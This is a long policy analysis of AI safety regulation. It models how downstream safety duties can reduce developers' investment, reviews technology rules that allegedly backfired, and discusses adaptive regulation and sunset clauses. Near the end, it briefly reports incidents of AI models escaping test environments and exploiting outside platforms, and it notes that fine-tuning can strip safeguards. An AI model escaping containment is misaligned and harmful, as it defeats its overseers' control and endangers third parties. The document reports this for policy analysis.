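The model assumes that the specialist always meets the floor. Suppose the general developer has stopped its safety work, and the specialist then ignores the law and adds its usual 0.25. Safety ends at 0.25, half of what it would have been without the rule, and the general developer earns 0.3125, less than if it had kept investing. It will therefore stop only if it thinks the chance of compliance is above 62.5%. At 70%, it stops and expected safety is 0.39, so partial enforcement can lower safety below the 0.45 reached under perfect compliance. If enforcement is poor enough to bring the chance down to 50%, the general developer keeps investing and the rule does no harm.

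The model assumes one firm at each stage, and competition between general developers should weaken the effect. The specialist earns 0.21 on top of a model with no safety work and 0.375 on top of one with the usual amount, so it would switch to a rival that still did the work. To do so, it would have to be able to tell the two models apart. Laufer points out in his own article on the paper, Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that a company making medical software can't easily identify weaknesses inherited from the underlying model.

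With several specialists, even a strong rule can lower safety in the fields it doesn't cover. The paper mostly leaves this case to later research, but its payoff functions extend to it directly. Suppose there are three identical specialists in different fields, and performance is ignored. Without a rule, the general developer collects revenue from all three, so it invests 0.75, more than it would with one specialist, and each product reaches 1. Now suppose a regulator sets a strict floor of 1.1 for medical software. The medical product will reach 1.1 whatever the general developer does, so only the other two fields give the developer a reason to invest, and it cuts its investment to 0.5. Medical software improves from 1 to 1.1, but products in the other two fields, where the medical regulator has no reason to look, fall from 1 to 0.75.

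Laufer and colleagues found that some weak floors still backfire when the firms know the rule and agree in advance on the revenue split that maximises their joint profit. In the safety-only version with a floor of 0.49, the general developer's share rises from 50% to almost 88%, safety is 0.49 and the specialist earns nothing.

But bargaining narrows the range of floors that backfire. With a floor of 0.42, the firms can cut the general developer's share to 30%. The developer would then earn 0.1275 by investing or 0.126 by coasting, so it invests, and safety stays at 0.5. Joint profit is 0.355, compared with at most 0.332 if the developer coasts. By this arithmetic, only floors above roughly 0.44 still backfire.

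In practice, many specialists pay a listed price for each use of a model instead of sharing revenue. If a safer product attracts more use, the general developer still earns more from safety, much as it would with a share of revenue. Otherwise, it had no commercial reason to make the specialist's product safer even without a rule, so a weak rule can do little to reduce its safety effort.

**Interchangeable safety work.** In the game, safety is one number to which both firms add, so the specialist can always make up what the general developer leaves out. In practice, some gaps in a model may be impossible to fill later. If the specialist could not reach the floor from a neglected model, it would quit and the general developer would lose its revenue too, so the threat that the law removed would return. The game also assumes that the specialist cannot make the model less safe, although Laufer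 and colleagues note research showing that fine-tuning can degrade a model's safeguards, especially when its weights are open.

These objections make the size of the effect in any real market very uncertain, but they do not refute the mechanism, which needs only a developer and a legally bound partner that will replace the developer's safety efforts. Laufer writes that the model does not measure any existing law.

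### Where duties fall downstream

New York City's hiring law is the clearest example of a downstream duty among the rules discussed so far, but it fits the model imperfectly because it sets no minimum standard. A vendor could still leave bias testing to its clients, who usually can't see the training data and so would struggle to replace the vendor's work.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both general developers and builders of applications. Builders of high-risk applications face detailed requirements, which the EU has postponed, while general developers whose models fall outside the systemic-risk class have much lighter duties. Once the postponed requirements apply, an application built on one of those models could resemble the case with a token upstream floor. Whether safety would fall depends on whether the standard for applications is stricter than what the market already delivers. The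 frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois put duties only on general developers, and in the model a floor on them alone can't lower safety.

The model complicates some of the usual advice on whom to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that policy works better the more precisely lawmakers identify the actor best placed to prevent a harm. Laufer thinks that looking for a single best-placed actor is the wrong approach, because a duty on one firm changes what the others do. Wang and Barocas favour rules aimed at use cases, but also want them to cover the whole chain of risk. In the model, covering the whole chain prevents a weak standard from lowering safety.

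To avoid the dangerous range, a drafter has to know how safe products would be without the law, which nobody can observe once the law exists. Copying current good practice into a downstream standard, a natural compromise between industry and its critics, sets the floor in or very near that range. A floor can also become too weak over time. If buyers start to pay 20% more for safety, the product in the example would reach a safety level of 0.6 without a rule, and a floor of 0.55 that once raised safety would now lower it.

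### What the effect would look like in data

Every specialist would comply with the standard and spend more on safety. These are the usual signs of success, so a regulator that collected data only from specialists would see nothing wrong.

If the theory is right, general developers would do less safety work on their models after a downstream rule, perhaps from the day it was announced, while specialists would do more. Finished products that used to vary in safety, many of them well above the new minimum, would cluster at that minimum. Testing this would require evidence from both stages, which a researcher could get by running the same safety tests on general models and on the products built from them, before and after the rule. Developers that sell mostly into the newly regulated field should cut back more than those that sell little there.

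Such a comparison would be rough, because there are so few developers of general models and because a model's test scores change for many reasons besides law. The EU's delay at least leaves time to record how safe applications and their underlying models are before the high-risk duties begin.

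## Technology rules said to have had the reverse effect

Game theory can show how a weak safety standard might lower safety, but not that any actual rule has backfired. For that, critics of regulation turn to older technology rules. Their examples often run different kinds of failure together, and three tests help to tell them apart:

- Aim: the outcome that got worse is the one the rule was meant to improve.
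- Comparison: there is a credible estimate of what would have happened without the rule.
- Duration: the effect outlasts the first scramble to adjust.

A rule has a reversed effect if it fails its own aim on all three tests. If it made progress toward its aim but people's reactions cancelled some of the gain, its effect was partly offset. If it made something else worse, that is a harm elsewhere, which may still be a good reason to repeal the rule.

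### Europe's privacy law and the companies behind websites

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires companies to limit the personal data they process, and regulators can fine them up to 4% of worldwide revenue.

Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors usually receive data about each visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 popular sites used throughout 2018, using a connection that made them look like a French user. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, especially Google and Facebook.

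Market concentration can rise even if every vendor loses customers. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Suppose one large vendor has 60 customers and four small ones have 10 each, so the measure is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40. If each vendor then loses 3 customers, the total falls by 15%, from 100 to 85, but the measure rises by 19%, to about 0.48, because the large vendor loses only 5% of its customers while each small one loses 30%.

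By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Among advertising vendors, the group regulators had criticised most, use was still 6% lower and concentration 6.3% higher.

The GDPR almost certainly caused the sudden drop, since three-quarters of it came within two days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret because websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so a return to the old level may still be below where vendor use would have been without the law. Johnson and colleagues could not find a clean control group, because the GDPR also covers foreign sites that target Europeans.

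Sites with a small share of European users cut more vendors than sites with a large share, because the possible fine was larger relative to their European revenue. A fine of 4% of worldwide revenue equals 80% of European revenue for a site that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe, but only 5% for a site that earns 80% there. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Until then, many sites loaded trackers before visitors had agreed to anything.

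Later research gives a better idea of the privacy gains. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) followed 294 publishers over 32 months and compared those subject to the law with those outside it. Tracking grew in both groups, but less under the GDPR. Covered publishers each had about four fewer trackers than they would have had without the law, a reduction of roughly 15%. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no sign that the law changed how trackers were distributed across phone apps.

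The law therefore brought a modest privacy gain on websites, kept small by weak enforcement, and apparently none in apps. Nothing suggests that it had the reverse effect on privacy. The increase in market concentration was a separate harm, and mostly temporary. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concludes from this concentration that smaller firms are increasingly at a disadvantage. That may be right, but some of the review's other evidence on small firms comes from 13 interviews and 103 survey responses, which record experts' beliefs about the law's effects.

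### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that over a third of available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and that the rate of new app releases then fell by 47.2%.

Janßen and colleagues theorize that the law affects old and new apps differently. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns and withdraws it if complying would cost more. The developer of a new app has to guess its earnings, and these guesses are poor, so a law that discourages launches also prevents some future successes. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. The researchers put these results into a model of the app market and calculated that the law would reduce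 the benefit to consumers by 32% in the long run.

In a response from the University of Oxford (2022), privacy researchers argued that the study had mostly measured a clean-up by Google. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated to a minimum technical standard. It had never purged old apps on that scale before. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR applied. Apple's store, also subject to the GDPR, had no similar drop. Its total stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018 and fell only from 2.03 million to 1.96 million in the third.

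The critics are more convincing about the apps that disappeared. Apple already removed outdated apps every year, so its store is a reasonable guide to what happened when only the law changed. The fall in launches is harder to dismiss, because deleting old apps doesn't prevent anyone from publishing new ones, though stricter checks by Google may have stopped some.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business. Its results still suggest that the law had an effect, but they don't show that it halved the number of new apps.

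The drop in the number of apps is a harmful side effect of the GDPR, which was meant to protect privacy, not to increase the supply of apps. The size of that harm is unknown. Apps became less intrusive after 2018, as the law intended, but this partly continued an earlier trend.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Service resumed on 28 April. Because the ban was sudden and applied to one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. All of them used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code that records the time of each change.

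| Study | Programmers and period after the ban | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | about 8,000, first two working days | software releases down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | over 36,000, first four working days | no overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022, four weeks of the ban and four after it | productivity down 6.4% |

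The first result attracted the most attention and is the weakest. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured "releases", finished versions of a program that others can download. On an average day only 2.4% of programmers published one, and Italy's ChatGPT ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and three other measures of activity showed no significant change.

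The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced this analysis. It found that less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT and that project owners accepted more of it, possibly because beginners often missed the chatbot's mistakes. Programmers overall closed fewer issues (the bugs and requests reported on a project) without ChatGPT.

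Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Code* that a few days is too short a period to judge work done in cycles of design, coding and testing. They compared Italy with France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Productivity, which they measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4%, and programmers took up fewer new programming languages. The longer period makes this the most useful of the three estimates.

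All three studies measure harms outside data protection, which was the Italian authority's aim. The ban made some progress on that aim. To return to Italy after the four-week block, OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give users throughout the European Union a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023). In March 2026, a Rome court annulled the authority's later order against OpenAI, issued in November 2024, because the authority lacked jurisdiction. The court did not examine the alleged breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains.

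Many Italians also looked for a way round the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs rose 52 points above the level the researchers expected. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from, was about 9% higher that week. These users had no more privacy than before the ban, and those who chose a careless VPN company may have had less, though nobody measured this.

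### Weak encryption for export

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could sell it freely at home but generally had to limit the secret key to 40 bits in products for export. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. The government wanted American software to sell abroad while its agencies could still read foreign messages.

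Because US export rules restricted strong encryption, Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker one to everyone else. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the weak version in eight days, using idle computers where he worked and studied. Foreigners could also get strong encryption from other sources. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which the rules let them export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

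A survey led by Lance Hoffman at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. The industry cited such counts as proof that US export controls on encryption had failed, and the government dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

The survey does not show that the controls caused foreign firms to write encryption software, because online commerce was growing everywhere and those firms would have written it anyway. Its count of products also doesn't show how many people used them. Most web users outside the United States probably kept whatever encryption came with their American browser, which was often weak. The controls may therefore have kept a good deal of foreign traffic readable through the 1990s, but the agencies that know how much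 have not published it. Foreign products seem to have only partly offset the controls' intended effect.

The lasting damage came from the export ciphers that developers had built into web software. Many servers still accepted them in 2015, long after the rules had gone. A browser and a server begin a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher. In March 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which an intruder altered the browser's opening message so that it requested the export version. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which several popular browsers accepted because of a bug. (These keys are of a different type, for which 512 bits is weak.) The intruder could work out the secret behind such a key in under eight hours on rented computers, for about $100, and then read or alter the traffic.

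More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were open to the attack. One was the public site of the National Security Agency, which had supported the export limits and is responsible for protecting government communications. That May, researchers published a second attack, Logjam, which exploited another export-grade method. The researchers knew of no criminals who had used either flaw.

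Nvidia's reduced chips for China are a recent example of weakening a product for export. Unlike chips, which eventually wear out, old code can stay in use until someone removes it.

### Satellites without American parts

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed just after take-off with an American-built satellite on board. Engineers from the American manufacturer helped investigate, and members of Congress concluded that such help could also improve China's missiles. From March 1999 Congress put commercial satellites and their components under the same export rules as weapons. American companies then needed State Department approval even to discuss many technical details with foreign customers.

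European manufacturers saw an opportunity. Alcatel's satellite business, later part of Thales Alenia Space, designed a satellite that it advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites from 2005 onward. According to a widely quoted industry figure, the American share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 83% in 1999 to 50% in 2008.

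How much of that fall the rules caused is disputed. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that they cost American manufacturers $21 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, space companies reported losing only about $600 million a year in foreign sales. Both figures come from companies that wanted looser rules. They cover somewhat different businesses, but the threefold gap still leaves the size of the damage uncertain.

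At the same time, the telecoms boom of the late 1990s collapsed, and orders for large communications satellites fell from more than 20 a year worldwide to fewer than ten in 2002. In a market that small, one order can move a country's share by several percentage points. European governments were also helping their manufacturers to merge and compete. The rules gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid American parts, but nobody has separated the rules' effect from the effects of these other changes.

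Market share is also the wrong outcome for judging the rules against their aim. Congress wanted to keep American know-how out of Chinese rockets, and American engineers did stop advising on Chinese launches. China partly offset this by obtaining satellites from Europe and developing its own, including one it sold to Nigeria that launched in 2007. The rules therefore withheld less from China than Congress had hoped, and the lost American sales were a separate cost.

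A later discovery slightly supports the rules. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unauthorised exports of electronics, some of which had ended up in the supposedly American-free satellites. The substitute had therefore depended partly on American parts, and Thales soon stopped offering it. In the same year Congress let the president loosen the controls for most countries, but not for China.

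### Age checks and the sites that ignore them

Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to verify users' ages in January 2023. Three years later, 25 states had such laws in effect, and 16 of them listed government identification as a way to comply, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025. Several large sites, including Pornhub, responded to the laws by blocking everyone in these states, including adults, while others ignored the laws.

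In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) compared Google searches in each state that passed an age-verification law with searches in a combination of states without one that had previously followed the same trend. After the laws, searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, searches for the largest that did not comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. The team had preregistered the design for a preprint, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), which limits the scope for picking out the most striking results.

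*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used individual browsing records, which, unlike search data, measure how long people spend on sites. Of every 100 hours that users in the affected states had spent on top adult sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access, so nothing changed there. Of the other 50, people kept 30 by using a VPN, moved 10 to non-compliant sites and gave up 10. Total viewing therefore fell by about 10%.

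Some critics say such laws make matters worse by sending people to more dangerous sites. Brown and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, which assumes that an hour on a compliant site does 1 unit of harm, with or without a VPN, and an hour on a non-compliant site does h units.

harm before = 50 + 50h

harm after = 30 + 60h

The change in total harm is 10h − 20, where h is the harm of an hour on a non-compliant site relative to an hour on a compliant one. The laws therefore increase total harm only if h is more than 2. If h is 3, the total rises from 200 to 210. Sites that ignore age laws may also be careless about illegal videos, so h could be above 2, but no one has measured it.

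The laws are meant to protect children, but these figures do not show what children did. A 13-year-old who stumbles on such sites is probably easier to keep out than an adult who pays for a VPN, but a determined 16-year-old may not be. On present evidence, users offset most of the effect, and a reversal is possible but unproven.

Britain began enforcing age checks in July 2025, and supporters and critics soon both claimed the results as support. *The Washington Post* examined traffic estimates for 90 of the largest adult sites and found that compliant sites were losing visitors while those ignoring the law gained them, according to Gizmodo's *Age Verification Is Driving People to Shadier Porn Sites*. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* treated this as hard evidence that such laws fail to protect children. But total visits to adult sites had fallen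 by a third, and visits to Pornhub by 77%, according to Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*, which cites the British regulator Ofcom.

The British fall of a third and the American fall of 10% may reflect similar behaviour. Traffic counts assign a visitor to the country where the connection appears to be. By that method, the American laws would appear to have cut viewing by 40%, because the count would lose both the 10 hours in every 100 that people gave up and the 30 they watched through VPNs. British viewing could therefore have fallen by much less than a third.

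The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British child-protection charity, surveyed adult pornography users, and 45% said they had visited sites without age checks (*Age verification has changed the way adults are watching porn*, 2026). Some of them may have used those sites before the law.

### Car exhausts, where industry adapted as intended

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in new cars' exhaust by 90% within five years, and nitrogen oxides by 90% within six. No manufacturer had equipment on the market that could do this. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production after January 1975.

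Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Suppliers such as Engelhard and Corning had developed it while the carmakers were asking for more time. Lead ruins the catalyst, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. Honda met the 1975 emission limits without a converter by redesigning its engine.

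The EPA and Congress postponed the deadlines for car emission limits several times. The limits for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel took full effect only in the early 1980s, and Congress's original target for nitrogen oxides did not take effect until the mid-1990s. But the EPA estimates that new cars now emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than those of 1970. Total pollution from cars also fell, even though Americans drove more than twice as many miles in 2000 as in 1970.

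It is fairly clear that carmakers would have done less to cut exhaust pollution without the requirement. Buyers gain almost nothing from their own car's cleaner exhaust, so they had little reason to pay for it. Before there was a firm requirement, carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices made by other companies in 1964, they fitted controls to the 1966 models. In 1969 they settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution equipment.

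Drivers offset some of the gain. Leaded petrol was cheaper, and EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of drivers had put it in cars that required unleaded, which destroyed the converter. The economist Howard Gruenspecht also pointed out in 1982 that strict standards make new cars more expensive, so some people keep their old, dirty ones for longer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could raise pollution for a while. Suppose an old car emits 10 units a year and a new one emits 2, or 1 under a stricter standard. If 100 owners replace their cars under the looser standard, the new cars emit 200 units. The stricter standard increases pollution that year if it makes 12 or more of those owners wait, because 12 old cars and 88 new ones emit 208 units. Gruenspecht calculated that the tighter limits for 1981 could increase some kinds of pollution for several years.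 This is not a reversal by the duration test, because the old cars eventually wore out and the new ones were cleaner.

### Why the exhaust rules held up better

None of these rules clearly meets all three tests for a reversed effect. Most fell short of their aims or caused other harm. The exhaust standards did far better than the rest.

| Rule | Verdict | Easiest way round it | What researchers measured |
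|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | small privacy gain, costs elsewhere | ignore it while nobody issues fines | trackers, market shares, apps |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | aim advanced, small cost elsewhere | VPN | programmers' output |
| Encryption exports | partly offset, long-lasting cost elsewhere | foreign software | number of foreign products |
| Satellite exports | partly offset, cost elsewhere | European satellites | American market share |
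| Age checks | mostly offset, reversal possible | VPN, non-compliant sites | searches and viewing time |
| Car exhausts | aim achieved late, some offset | keep an old car | pollution per mile |

How easily people could find a substitute explains much of the difference. A viewer could switch to another website in seconds or set up a VPN in a few minutes. A satellite operator needed years to get a design meant to have no American parts, and it still turned out to contain some. A driver's alternative to a cleaner new car in 1975 was an old car, which got worse every year.

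A rule's effect also depends on whether competitors can avoid the rule. The exhaust limits applied to every new car sold in the United States, including imports, so no carmaker could win American customers by ignoring them. The satellite and encryption rules burdened only American sellers, so foreign competitors could take their business. With age checks, sites that broke the law gained the visitors that compliant sites lost. When breaking a rule wins customers, the rule needs much stronger enforcement than one that treats all sellers in a market alike.

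The exhaust standards also limited nearly the thing lawmakers cared about, in grams of pollution per mile, and officials could measure it by running a car on rollers. Even so, Volkswagen later found a way to cheat the test. Johnson and colleagues contrast this with privacy law, where compliance has many dimensions, depends partly on judgement and is hard to see from outside, so regulators and firms can disagree about whether a firm has complied.

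Economists can count apps, satellites and lines of code, but they can't easily count the messages an intelligence agency managed to read or the missile improvements China never made. Studies of technology rules therefore tend to measure side effects precisely and intended benefits poorly or not at all. They would likely document a long list of side effects even if many of the rules had worked.

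## Adaptive regulation and sunset clauses

Regulators who cannot predict how firms will react to a rule can still plan to observe the reaction and correct the rule. Under adaptive regulation, the law that creates a rule also sets out a procedure for collecting evidence and revising it.

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) set two conditions for such adaptation. Officials must commit in advance to reassessing a policy, and someone must systematically gather new facts for the reassessment. The US highway safety agency met only the second condition. It published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had changed because of them.

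McCray and colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising federal rules, and only five met both conditions. Six others were promises of regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried them out. They found the cases by asking lawyers and officials, so five in 32 is not a reliable rate. If anything, it is probably too high, because people are more likely to remember initiatives that produced results.

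The most developed of the five is the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for common air pollutants. Congress told the agency to review each health standard every five years. The EPA was often late and began several reviews only after lawsuits, but the reviews changed what it measured. Early soot standards covered all airborne particles. Research then showed that smaller particles were more strongly linked to illness, so the agency limited particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5. A regulator facing proxy drift needs to be able to change its measure in this way, because adjusting the threshold doesn't help much when the measure itself is wrong.

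In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what aircraft makers must do. Congress made the board fully independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s in 1974 and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's advice.

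Separation still leaves the decision open to politics. In December 2020 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre, and in February 2024, under a new president, it cut the limit to 9.

AI regulators also face a problem that these programmes did not, because a company knows when the next review is due and can change what the reviewers will find. Soot does not become more or less harmful because the EPA has scheduled a review. Nor do reviews affect the sea, the main uncertainty in the Dutch Delta Programme for flood defences. *Planned Adaptive Regulation*, by Judge and Petersen, recommends the Delta Programme as a model for managing uncertainty more widely.

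### Who has to act for the rule to change

Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who study environmental policy at Duke University, distinguish automatic adaptation, in which a formula changes the rule, from discretionary adaptation, in which officials decide each time. Discretionary adaptation can follow a timetable or happen when the regulator chooses.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who has written a book on such clauses, treats an evaluation before the expiry date as part of their purpose. The main difference from a review clause is that the rule lapses if lawmakers do nothing.

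| Type | Example | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | US air-quality standards | the rule stays |
| Formula | size above which companies must report a US merger | the rule changes anyway |
| Discretion | the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold | the rule stays |
| Sunset clause | the US assault weapons ban of 1994 | the rule ends |

A review leaves a rule in place unless its opponents win support for changing it, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win support for keeping it. A formula, once it is law, updates a rule without anyone having to win support again. For example, Congress tied the merger threshold to the growth of the economy, and it rose from $50 million in the early 2000s to $126.4 million in 2025 without another vote.

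### Europe's power to move its threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as grounds for a change, but sets no deadline for the Commission to consider one.

Pressure to use the power came early. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that in July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own firms. Experts including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

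Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models that August. In mid-October, Rijo (2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25 in *Explaining frontier model*.

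The delay is partly reasonable. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it, and the act does not specify which should matter more to the Commission. Developers had also been preparing for 10^25 since 2024. But leaving the threshold unchanged has effects too, because models trained with that much compute become more capable every year.

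If regulators raised the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommended, they might soon have to change it again. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites Epoch AI projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those numbers may be too high, because Anthropic has since shown that a company can advance the frontier below 10^26. A regulator who had raised the threshold because of these projections might already need to lower it again.

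### California's yearly review

California considered letting officials update the definitions in its AI safety legislation, then decided against it. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly regulations updating which models it covered. An early version of its successor, which is now in force, would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer". Legislators removed that power by September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

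Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The legislature can ignore its advice.

The law also requires the department to consider federal and international standards, the views of interested groups, whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. A compute threshold meets the last three criteria better than a test of dangerous abilities would, so the department will probably recommend another compute figure, even if it finds that compute has become a poor guide to danger.

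The timing was also unlucky. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only public comments submitted before 1 June 2026. OpenAI published its statement on the Hugging Face incident in July, and Anthropic disclosed the compute behind its Claude models in December, so the public could not comment on either through the review. The department can still take both into account, because it must assess recent developments.

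Meanwhile, California began a larger revision outside this schedule. Governor Newsom ordered a separate study, and on 18 November 2026 his administration proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing during training as well as before release, and state powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Newsom linked the proposals to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January.

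McCray and colleagues call revision after a visible failure "reality bites back" and contrast it with planned adaptation. The two can overlap if investigators are ready beforehand, as they are for air crashes. The incident reports required by California's law could provide similar preparation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law was meant to generate evidence for later policy by requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and letting the state check them. But the state found that the Hugging Face hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The reporting requirement, which was designed for learning, therefore missed the most instructive incident of the law's first year, and legislators learned about it from OpenAI's announcement and the news.

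### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Lawmakers explained the change in a recital printed in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026). They said compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards meant to show firms how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise them. The delays did occur, and firms could hardly prove they met standards that did not yet exist.

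Companies also lobbied heavily. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no "stop the clock", but four months later the Commission proposed a delay.

The postponement was not planned adaptation by the standard of McCray and colleagues, because nobody had scheduled it and no firm had yet had to comply with the duties. Lawmakers had learned that their own preparations were behind schedule, which is a good reason to wait, but they had no evidence about the duties' effects, such as whether they would make hiring software or medical devices safer.

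The original proposal came closer to an adaptive rule. The duties would have begun a fixed number of months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with final dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Firms now know when to be ready, but the dates no longer depend on whether the standards and support are ready, even though their lateness justified the delay. If the standards are late again, it will be just as reasonable to ask for more time in 2027.

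The omnibus contained one clear response to new evidence. After "nudification" apps spread, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent.

A firm that did nothing before July 2026 did better than one that had prepared on time. Firms may remember this when the new dates approach, so the delay could make them less likely to prepare for the next deadline.

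### Rules that end by themselves

The US assault weapons ban expired in 2004 under a ten-year sunset clause. The 1994 law had banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Manufacturers increased production before the ban began, and the law exempted weapons and magazines that already existed. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department concluded that the benefits of renewal would probably be small at best, but warned that the exempted stock had delayed any effect.

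Congress never really judged that evidence. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another bill and then rejected the whole bill. The House did not vote on renewal, and the ban expired in September. Lawmakers who wanted the ban to end only had to keep renewal off the agenda.

Rules sometimes stay in force after the law authorizing them expires. American export controls on civilian technology rested on the Export Administration Act of 1979, which lapsed in 1994 and, after a brief revival, again in 2001. Presidents kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency and extending it every year, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018.

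Other laws with sunset clauses are routinely renewed. In 1998 Congress barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. It extended the bar repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. By then, providers and customers were used to untaxed access, and any lawmaker who let the bar expire would have been blamed for a new tax.

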